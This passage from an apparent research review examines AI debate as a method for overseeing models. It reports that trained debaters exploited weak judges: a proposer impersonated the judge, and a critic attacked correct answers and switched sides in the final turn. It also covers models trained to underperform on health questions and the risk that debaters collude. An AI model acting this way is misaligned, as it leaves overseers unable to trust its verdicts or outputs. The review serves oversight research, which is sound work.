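| Ministral-3-8B, multiple choice | 62.0 | 65.3 | 83.5 | 84.1 | 14.8 |

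Sharing answers never beat revising alone, though the differences for Llama could be due to chance. Qwen and Llama agreed more after reading one another's work but did not become more accurate. On arithmetic, Qwen did better still, at 63.2%, when its copies read reasoning about unrelated problems.

Ministral failed differently on arithmetic. Its copies abandoned most of their correct answers and ended up agreeing less. In the last round, at least one copy had the right answer to 53.0% of the problems, but voting produced the right answer for only 20.7%. That is below the 24.7% that a single copy got right on its first attempt.

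On the multiple-choice questions, Qwen corrected 18.9% of its wrong answers and abandoned 12.9% of its right ones. Bertalanič and Fortuna consider this exchange constructive and blame the vote for the poor result. But the two percentages apply to groups of different sizes. If 60 of 100 copies are right, about eight of them switch to a wrong answer, and about eight of the other 40 switch to the right one. So at around 60% accuracy, sharing answers gains nothing under any voting rule.

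These models are much weaker than the best current ones, and they may have abandoned their answers partly because they were asked to revise at all. *What Does Multi-Agent Debate Actually Change?* (2026) reports far more stable answers. In conversations between two models without assigned sides, a model changed its answer in only 4.1% of turns when paired with a copy of itself and in about 5% when paired with a different model.

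Most answer changes followed a concession. When a model strongly agreed with a partner that had just pushed back, it changed its answer every time if the two were the same model or from the same family, and 55% of the time if they were from different families. When it kept disagreeing, it changed its answer at most 3.1% of the time. These figures don't show what caused the concessions or whether the new answers were better.

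### Twenty turns on opposite sides

Assigning opposite sides doesn't prevent drift in a long conversation. In *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, Ko and Geiping (2026) ran 20-turn debates on controversial topics such as tuition-free college. The prompts described an online discussion forum and told one model that it believed in the proposal and the other that it didn't. Nobody judged the debates, and neither model could win.

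Another language model scored how far each message agreed with the previous one, from −1 for outright rejection to 1 for full endorsement. The average rose from 0.28 in the opening turns to 0.69 in the last three. The scoring model also sorted the moves in each message into eight types. The table shows what percentage of moves were rebuttals or concessions in the first three and last three turns.

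| Model | Rebuttals, early | Rebuttals, late | Concessions, early | Concessions, late |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku | 27.1 | 3.3 | 11.5 | 12.6 |
| GPT-4o mini | 18.4 | 2.7 | 18.9 | 4.4 |
| Gemini Flash Lite | 25.9 | 7.0 | 14.8 | 7.2 |
| Grok 4.1 | 25.5 | 15.6 | 7.1 | 2.2 |
| Nemotron | 7.3 | 1.7 | 7.9 | 1.1 |
| Qwen 3.5 | 27.2 | 3.0 | 8.4 | 7.4 |

Concessions became rarer for five of the six models because, once they had stopped disagreeing, they had little left to concede. About half of GPT-4o mini's late moves were thanks and other remarks with no argument in them, up from 1.5% at the start. In a debate on banning phones, Claude Haiku asked whether the two models had "actually stress-tested this consensus". Gemini praised the insight, and they kept agreeing, each time at a more abstract level.

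An agreeable tone doesn't always mean that a model has changed its position, and a polite critic is fine for oversight as long as it still points out the flaw. After every turn, each model also rated its own stance on a questionnaire. The Gemini, GPT and Qwen models tended to move towards neutral, and GPT models assigned to oppose a proposal sometimes came to support it. Grok kept a strong stance throughout, even though its agreement score rose from −0.12 to 0.36.

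Ko and Geiping come closest to counting concessions turn by turn when debaters are assigned sides. There seems to be no comparable count for debaters who win or lose by a judge's verdict. This gap is serious because a debater who gives way in the 2018 game loses, while the forum debates gave neither model a reason to hold out. The forum questions also had no agreed right answer, so moving towards the middle may have been sensible.

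### Two debaters who both expect to win

Over shorter debates, models with assigned sides become more confident of winning. Prasad and Nguyen (2025), in *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win*, ran 60 policy debates among ten models. Each debate had an opening, a rebuttal and a closing speech, and both sides wrote at the same time. After each speech, each model privately stated its chance of winning.

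The models' average estimate of their own chance of winning was 72.9% after the openings, 77.7% after the rebuttals and 83.3% after the closings. Since only one side can win, the two estimates in a debate should add up to about 100%, but by the end they added up to 167% on average. In 61.7% of the debates, both models' final estimates were above 75%.

Copies of one model also overestimated their chances of winning when they debated each other. When they were told that their opponent was equally capable, their confidence rose from 64.1% to 75.2% during the debate. When they were told that their chance of winning was exactly 50%, it still rose from 50.0% to 57.1%.

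A debater that puts its chances of winning at 83% will keep arguing however weak its case is, so developers can't rely on resignation to end a debate and would need a fixed turn limit.

Overconfidence also affects which deals two copies would both prefer. Kovařík had assumed there would be few such deals. If each copy thinks it has a 75% chance of winning, both will keep arguing rather than let a coin flip decide, which helps keep them opposed. But both might welcome an argument that confuses the judge, because each would expect to benefit from the confusion.

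Prasad and Nguyen didn't test whether the models would have conceded if allowed to, because their prompts required every rebuttal to quote and answer one of the opponent's claims. The models also faced no penalty for stating a wrong probability, so they might not act on the probabilities they stated.

### Arguing against one's own belief

A model assigned a side may have to argue for something it would otherwise reject. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) studied this in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive*, using 145 questions, mostly moral dilemmas, on which four models gave consistent answers even when the wording changed. The models then debated one another, and a weaker model judged the debates. Each side had three turns of about 200 words.

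The models won less often when they argued against their own beliefs. But when GPT-5 compared single arguments by the same model, without knowing which side the model believed, it preferred the ones that went against the model's beliefs. It rated them as clearer and more relevant, with more evidence and more attacks on the opponent. So a prompt can make a model argue hard for a side it rejects, at least for three turns.

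Carro and colleagues suggest that lying may take more effort and so produce more elaborate arguments. The judge's own opinions could also explain the result. In about 85% of debates on a given question, the judge picked the same side regardless of which debater argued for it. If language models tend to share moral views, a debater who argues for its own belief usually has a judge who already agrees. The questions had no correct answers, so the experiment can't show whether the judge was right to be persuaded.

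Before some debates, one model read a description of the judge and then chose its side. The description always gave the judge views that conflicted with the model's own. The models often switched to the judge's side, but they rarely abandoned their own view without a description. If both debaters were free to choose, they could therefore agree on an answer because it matches the judge's prejudice, even without colluding.

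### Whether later turns change the verdict

Irving and colleagues wanted further argument to be unconvincing by the end of a debate. They proposed testing this by asking for the judge's opinion after different statements. If each new statement still swings the judge to the other side, the debate isn't working.

Carro and colleagues' debates may not have settled in this sense. When the models spoke in turn, the judge favored the second speaker in nearly every pairing. The second speaker could answer the opponent's latest argument in every round and always had the last word.

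*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* tested the effect of later turns by leaving them out. A strong model solved a coding or logic problem, and a critic said whether it agreed with the solution. Both then made further speeches before a weaker model judged the solution. In a shorter version, the judge saw only the solution and the critic's first message. For the three pairs of debater and judge where debate helped, the two versions led to the same verdict 94% to 99% of the time.

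The same researchers, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, later added mathematics problems. *When does debate help a weak judge?* compares debates with and without rebuttals for eight combinations of task and models. It scores judges by macro-F1, which gives equal weight to performance on correct and incorrect solutions. The effect of adding rebuttals ranged from a loss of 5.0 points to a gain of 1.9, with an average loss of about half a point.

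Extra speeches did more harm when there was no critic. On the mathematics problems, when only the proposer kept defending its solution, the judges' performance fell by between 7 and 11 points because they became too willing to agree. With a critic present, it fell by at most 5 points. So a critic may be useful in later turns mainly because it limits the harm from the proposer's extra speeches.

These debates were not zero-sum, however, because the critic and the proposer could both win. The critic chose whether to agree with the solution and couldn't change sides afterwards. A commenter on the post said this sounded more like "a scaffolded grader" than adversarial debate, and Elasky and colleagues agreed that it wasn't adversarial. The models whose rebuttals they removed had not been prompted to oppose each other at all costs or trained to win.

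The judges also relied heavily on the critic's opinion. With the larger Qwen models on coding problems, the judge's recall was 0.88 when the critic was right and 0.47 when the critic was wrong. Some of this drop occurs because critics tend to be wrong on harder problems. But Elasky and colleagues suspect that the judges were often just endorsing the critic's view, and a judge who has already endorsed it gains little from a rebuttal.

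### Questions that one objection can settle

A coding problem is a poor test of whether debate needs many turns. A program is correct if it gives the right output for every valid input, so if Alice's program is wrong, Bob can name an input on which it fails, and the judge can work through that one case. In the complexity argument, the claim has the form "there is a program such that for every input, the output is right", which takes two moves, and a third adds nothing once the judge can check Bob's example.

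The theory therefore predicts the experiment's result. It predicts a benefit from later turns only if Bob's objection might have a flaw that the judge would miss. A judge who stopped the vacation debate after Alice's point about the passport would not hear about the expedited service. In the prime-counting debate, a judge who stopped after the first split would know only that Bob disputed one of Alice's two counts, not who was right.

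Researchers could test the theory more directly by cutting such debates short at different points. If the theory is right, judges should do little better than guessing until the last few turns. Kenton and colleagues provide some indirect evidence that later turns matter. Their weakened judge led to nearly the same accuracy when Alice replied as their normal judge did without a reply.

An experiment with two or three turns could also easily miss a small tendency to give way that would ruin a debate of 40. If Bob wrongly conceded in 4.1% of turns, the rate at which paired copies without assigned sides changed their answers, he would get through two turns without wrongly conceding 92% of the time, but through the 40 turns of the large prime count only 19% of the time. The 4.1% rate is only an illustration.

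## What happens when debaters are trained against each other

When researchers train debaters with opposed rewards, the critic usually learns to keep attacking. But it also learns to attack correct answers, and a weak judge often believes it.

### Forgetting how to expose a lie

The 2018 proposal for debate describes how training could cycle. The two debaters, Alice and Bob, both learn to be honest and to point out flaws. Once Alice stops lying, Bob gets no practice at exposing lies and forgets how. Alice then goes back to lying and wins until Bob relearns how to expose her. A possible remedy is to make the current debaters also play against earlier versions of themselves. The first AlphaGo was trained this way, though later versions worked without it.

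Opposed payoffs remove one reason for Bob to stop attacking. In the payoff table for the basic game, he gains 0.10 by attacking even a sound answer, so he should keep attacking when Alice is honest. But the payoffs don't keep his attacks accurate. When every answer is right and the judge never errs, every critique loses, so training doesn't favor careful critiques over careless ones. If the judge sometimes errs, training rewards only the critiques that mislead the judge. A long run of honest answers could therefore leave Bob attacking as often as before but worse at finding real flaws.

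*Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (Arnesen, Rein and Michael, 2024) found that judges were about 4 percentage points more accurate at answering questions on short stories after the debaters had trained against themselves. Training a model to persuade the judge without an opponent did not produce a similar gain.

### Training with no opponent

*More Convincing, Not More Correct* (Zhou, 2026) shows how badly training can go without a critic. A 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model answered grade-school math problems and judged its own answers without seeing the correct ones. Training then made it favor the kind of answer it had accepted over the kind it had rejected. After two rounds, the model accepted 93.8% of its answers to the test problems, up from 71.6%, but the share that were correct stayed at about 20%.

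Zhou had suppressed the model's step-by-step reasoning to keep its accuracy low. The judge can mistakenly pass only wrong answers, so if a share *a* of the answers is correct, its pass rate can exceed the model's accuracy by at most 1 − *a*. Here the limit was about 80 points, and the gap reached 73.5. In a run where the model could reason, its accuracy started at 83.6%, and the gap was only 8.6 points.

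Adding judges didn't solve the problem. When three models from different families all had to approve an answer, they still accepted 55% of the wrong answers in one run and 65% on average across three runs. Training the model to satisfy all three judges raised this to 73%. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* mentions diverse juries as a possible remedy for systematic judging errors in debate. Zhou's result suggests that such juries help only if their members don't find the same wrong answers plausible.

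Making the judge write down its own answer before comparing it with the model's did work. The judge then accepted only 1.2% of wrong answers, compared with 71.9% when merely prompted to recompute the answer. But this judge could solve 93% of the problems by itself. Debate is meant for problems that the judge can't solve, where this method would reject most correct answers because they wouldn't match the judge's own.

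### A critic that learns alongside the proposer

Kenton and colleagues compared training with and without a critic. They trained a Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model on competition mathematics, with the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as a fixed judge. The judge could solve about two thirds of the problems alone. The trained model started slightly below that level but soon overtook it. In the debate runs, the same model played both Alice and Bob, and every batch trained both roles. Alice wrote a solution, Bob critiqued it, and in some runs Alice replied. Their rewards from the verdict always added up to one.

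Without Bob, Alice learned to exploit the judge. By the time training was 30% complete, about 90% of her solutions contained comments that impersonated the judge or an opponent. The judge's written assessments shrank from about 3,000 words to 500. Alice's reward kept rising while her accuracy peaked and then fell.

With Bob, the judge stayed good at telling right answers from wrong ones for much longer. Alice's accuracy peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without him, and then held steady. Training on the true answers gave 77.3%, so adding Bob closed about 45% of the gap between 72.6% and 77.3%. The steadiness probably matters more than the two extra points, because developers who lack the true answers can't see when accuracy peaks and so don't know when to stop training.

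Bob often conceded early in training but rarely by the end. Kenton and colleagues looked for cycles by matching each version of one debater against slightly earlier and later versions of the other. Bob improved for roughly the first quarter of training and Alice for the first 40%. After that, neither clearly improved, and there was no obvious cycling.

This is only weak evidence against the 2018 worry. Even at Alice's peak, about a quarter of her answers were wrong, so Bob always had real errors to practise on. The comparisons were also between versions only 5% of the training run apart, which could miss a slow cycle.

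The judge was still fooled at times. Bob learned to point out steps that Alice had skipped, but he also learned to quibble over the wording of problems. The quibbling won him some of the judge's votes, though rarely a majority. In their account of the work, Kenton and colleagues say that Bob also used bold type and capital letters and demanded that the judge reject Alice's solution for its catastrophic flaw. They accept that Bob may lie, because only Alice's opening answer matters after training. They compare him to a defense attorney who argues as hard as possible whether or not the client is guilty.

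That is reasonable as long as Bob's lies don't stop Alice from learning. They did stop her in the early runs without a word limit, where Bob won almost every debate and Alice's accuracy collapsed. If she loses whatever she writes, she can't learn from her reward which solutions are better.

Another experiment by Kenton and colleagues suggests that opposed rewards aren't enough without a chance to criticise. They showed the judge two solutions to the same problem and rewarded only the one it preferred. This contest is also zero-sum, but neither solution responds to the other. The model learned to exploit the judge even faster than when the judge assessed one solution at a time.

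### A critic that attacks everything

Kenton and colleagues contrast their results with a concurrent experiment in which the critic exploited the judge much more. Both debaters in that experiment were Qwen3-30B-A3B, with shared weights and zero-sum rewards. The problems came from MATH, an easier set of competition questions. The judge was either the much weaker Llama 3.1 8B or a fixed copy of the debaters' model. Some debates had two turns, and others had four, with Bob speaking last.

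Alice's accuracy rose during training. With the weaker judge, it ended up higher than without an opponent, but lower than when her reward was based on the true answers. Bob learned to condemn every solution in harsh, emotive language, and the judge increasingly rejected correct ones. In the four-turn debates, he learned to agree with Alice at first and then oppose her in his last speech, when she could no longer reply. The same thing happened with the stronger judge, but more slowly.

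Alice improved even as the judge got worse because training only requires correct solutions to do better than wrong ones. If Bob's attacks leave a correct solution with a 10% chance of acceptance and a wrong one with a 2% chance, the judge rejects nearly everything, but Alice is still five times as likely to win with a correct solution. She stops improving only when her chance of winning no longer depends on whether her solution is correct.

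These results come from a single training run for each setup, so the exact ordering may not replicate. But there are good reasons to expect a more reckless critic here than in the main DeepMind experiment. The debaters could already solve most MATH problems, so Bob met fewer wrong solutions and had less to gain from learning to find real errors. Kenton and colleagues think the debaters' ability on MATH is also why the experimenters limited their reasoning to 768 tokens. In addition, Bob's critiques had no strict limit of 50 to 150 words.

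The experimenters suggest penalising Bob when Alice can show that his critique is spurious, or having both debaters make their final statements at the same time so that Bob doesn't get the last word. A penalty would work only if the judge could recognise a spurious critique, which this judge failed to do.

### Choosing the best of many attempts

The research group Arcadia Alignment used best-of-*n* sampling in place of training to separate the effect of having a critic from the effect of making the critic stronger. This method takes less compute than training and leaves the model's weights unchanged. It samples many replies and keeps the one that does best with the judge.

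The main experiments used 28 problems covering programming, visual puzzles and formal proofs. For each problem, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 50 solutions, 50 critiques of each solution and, in a longer version, 20 replies to each critique. This took about 52,500 model calls and cost about $500 per problem. A weaker model, Qwen3.6-35B, judged how likely each solution was to be correct. This probability was the score for Alice, who wrote the solutions, and Bob, who wrote the critiques, aimed to lower it, so the game was zero-sum.

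With no critic, choosing the solutions that the judge rated highest raised accuracy on the visual puzzles by about 20 percentage points but lowered it on the programming problems, even as the judge became more confident in the chosen solutions. Adding a critique reversed that drop and also reduced exploitation of the judge on the formal proofs. A reply from Alice improved accuracy further on the programming problems and puzzles but lowered it on the proofs.

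Making Bob stronger by choosing his most damaging critique hardly changed Alice's accuracy. According to a follow-up comment on the study, averaging the judge's scores over extra critiques helped a lot, while picking the harshest critique usually added little.

In the study, selecting for harsher attacks made little difference, but even Bob's ordinary critiques were adversarial, because he was prompted to argue that the solution was wrong and was not allowed to concede. The result therefore doesn't show that opposition is unimportant.

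Some of the critiques were also weak. Because the debaters couldn't reason privately first, Bob often listed and withdrew several supposed flaws before finding a real one, and by then the judge had reason to distrust him. Choosing stronger critiques helped in five of the ten programming problems, because those critiques more often identified an input on which Alice's program failed. In another problem, even the strongest critique didn't identify such an input, and choosing the most persuasive critique lowered accuracy.

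One of the successful critiques itself contains a mistake. In the problem, a walker starts at the centre of a tree, where *N* arms of *M* vertices each meet, and moves at random. The program must compute the average number of steps the walker takes to visit every vertex. Alice's program used the formula *NM*(*NM* + *N* − 1), which she had checked against only one example.

In a weak critique, the critic tested the formula on a case with two arms of one vertex each, calculated an average of 6 steps and said that the formula matched. The judge gave Alice a 59% chance of being right. In a stronger critique, the critic tested the same case but calculated an average of 4 steps, and the judge's estimate fell to zero.

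The correct average is 5. The walker reaches one arm on the first step and returns on the second. From the centre, it then needs 3 more steps on average, because half the time it goes back to the arm it has already visited and loses two steps. The stronger critique was therefore right that Alice's formula is wrong, but the figure that persuaded the judge is also wrong. The judge could have rejected a correct program because of the same bad arithmetic.

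Kenton and colleagues, by contrast, found that the critic had to learn. In their preliminary runs, a critic that stayed fixed during training was no better than no critic. A trained critic didn't help either when debates could end in a draw. Best-of-*n* can only choose among outputs the model already produces, but reinforcement learning can teach Alice new tricks over thousands of problems, and a fixed critic may be unable to answer them.

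When Kenton and colleagues trained on only a fifth of their problems, skill at exploiting the judge carried over to new problems more easily than mathematical skill did. Best-of-*n* treats each problem separately, so it can't reveal a trick that Alice learns on one problem and uses on the next. Their unchanging critic may also have kept conceding, as their trained critic did at first, whereas Arcadia Alignment ruled out concessions. Nobody has tested which difference matters most.

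### Starting with a critic that gives way

In most of these experiments, Bob started with no particular reason to protect Alice. In a study of exploration hacking, Brown, Kirch and colleagues instead started with a critic that gave way, to see whether training would change it.

In their first experiment, a fixed model answered multiple-choice questions and lied on half of them. The critic, Llama 3.1 8B, then agreed or disagreed in a single round. The researchers had trained it to accept any claim about health but judge other subjects normally. They used only questions that the critic could answer correctly when asked directly, so when it accepted a lie, the cause was a lack of opposition rather than a lack of knowledge.

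The payoffs weren't zero-sum. The critic earned a point for agreeing with a true answer or rejecting a lie. If it accepted a lie about health, a judge of strength *c* withheld the point with probability *c*. With *c* = 0.1, accepting such a lie earned 0.9 points on average and rejecting it earned 1. In a zero-sum game, the critic would have earned nothing if the judge accepted the lie.

The deferential critic initially caught about 8% of the lies about health. After 6,380 training steps with a perfect judge, it caught about 74% and was still improving. A critic without the special training had levelled off near 90% much earlier. The deferential critic lagged further behind when the judge was weaker. Rewarding agreement with lies didn't help, but Brown and colleagues can't tell how much of the lag came from the smaller average penalty and how much from its randomness.

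The researchers also made recovery easier by using a training variant that lets the critic learn even when all its replies fail. A critic that accepts a lie every time would learn nothing from training that only compares sampled replies.

Kenton and colleagues tested a similar problem with opposed rewards. In some runs with their weakened judge, they told Alice to give wrong answers and Bob to lead the judge to the wrong verdict, which meant defending Alice when she was wrong. At first, Bob often missed obvious errors or conceded to bad mathematics, and Alice sometimes gave herself away with remarks such as "Wait, I was supposed to give a wrong answer".

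Training brought Alice's peak accuracy to roughly the level it reached without these instructions, but Bob continued to invent errors in her work, and the judge believed him. This fits his incentives, since he lost reward for defending a wrong answer but could earn it by attacking a right one. Training therefore opposed only half of his instructions. Kenton and colleagues call this a relatively mild test, since a model may give up a goal from its prompt more readily than one it acquired in training.

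### Why longer debates slowed recovery

In their second experiment, Brown and colleagues trained both debaters, using Qwen3-30B-A3B with shared weights and zero-sum rewards. Earlier training had taught the model to give wrong answers on every subject. During debate training, the researchers prompted it to keep doing so on health questions, by always choosing answer A, but to answer all other questions normally. The debaters could agree, disagree or change their answers in any round. The judge was either a program that had the correct answers or a Qwen3 model of varying size.

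Alice's answers recovered almost to the model's original accuracy on most questions, but much more slowly on health questions, especially in longer debates. Longer debates give the debaters more chances to coordinate on a wrong answer, so this looks like collusion, but they agreed less often on health questions than on others. The judge also tended to penalise attempts to answer badly, and changing the judge made little difference.

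Brown and colleagues favor the explanation that learning stopped carrying over between subjects. Only about 14% of the training questions were about health. Without the instruction to answer health questions badly, training on only the other questions improved the health answers almost as much as training on all of them, but with the instruction it hardly helped. When half of the training questions were about health, both groups recovered at the same rate.

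The debaters learned slowly even though their rewards were opposed and they weren't successfully colluding. Developers might easily misread this, because slow improvement on one subject looks much the same whether Bob is protecting Alice or both are just learning slowly. In practice, developers also wouldn't know which questions to add to the training mix.

### A test of prover-estimator debate

Guan and Hou tried to train debaters for the protocol in which Bob gives probabilities instead of naming the flaw. Alice and Bob started as copies of Llama 3.2 1B but were trained separately. They debated questions about long passages from QuALITY, a reading-comprehension test. Larger models, GPT-5 mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash, judged the final subclaims by majority vote.

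Bob's reward depended only on how close his probabilities were to the judge's answers. Alice's reward came from finding subclaims that Bob had misjudged and from reaching correct final answers. These rewards partly conflict but don't add up to a constant, so this wasn't the zero-sum game that the theory assumes.

Bob learned little. His accuracy stayed around 60%, and in a sample debate from a run with a 3-billion-parameter model, all his estimates were close to 50%, even though he could read the passage. The theory's other assumptions failed too, because Alice's subclaims were often incoherent and her rewards were too noisy for her to learn much from them.

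Guan and Hou's experiment can't establish their conclusion that the failure was structural rather than a matter of scale. They updated Alice only once every five iterations, or about 20 times in a 100-iteration run. They also tried models with 3 billion and 8 billion parameters, with similar results, but the larger one took four days to run 120 iterations. Models this small may be unable to break a long passage into coherent claims, whatever the rewards. The debates were also too shallow for the kind of obfuscation the protocol is meant to prevent.

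### Lost opposition, weak critics and weak judges

The failures have different causes, and developers can partly tell them apart by checking whether Bob attacked, whether he could find a real flaw, and whether the judge responded correctly.

| What went wrong | Did Bob attack? | Could he find a real flaw? | Did the judge respond correctly? | Main cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bob accepted lies about health | No | Yes | Only as often as the researchers chose | Lost opposition |
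| Bob couldn't find an input that broke the program | Yes | No | Sometimes | Weak critic |
| Bob defeated correct solutions | Yes | There was none | No | Weak judge |
| Bob's probabilities barely improved | Not directly | Rarely | Unreliably | Weak debaters and a noisy judge |

A larger prize for winning could make Bob stop accepting lies, but it would probably also give him more reason to mislead a weak judge.

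Kenton and colleagues used true answers to test whether the weakness lay in Bob, the critic, or in the judge. They kept Alice's solutions fixed and trained only Bob. When they rewarded him for correctly classifying her solutions, he learned to do it reasonably well. When they rewarded him for convincing the judge of the correct verdict, he improved only slowly. So he could recognise errors but had trouble convincing the judge of them. The judge's verdicts may have been too noisy to learn from, or the judge may rarely have changed its verdict.

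This fits the finding in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* that a better critic helps only if the judge checks its claims. Training can improve the critic, but it never improved the judge in these experiments. Training also gives Bob a reason to look for claims that the judge will accept without checking.

Kenton and colleagues warn that debate gives an accurate signal only if both models try as hard as they can to win, and that already misaligned models could easily collude. They propose starting debate training before models become misaligned. None of these experiments began with two capable debaters that shared a hidden goal they valued more than winning.
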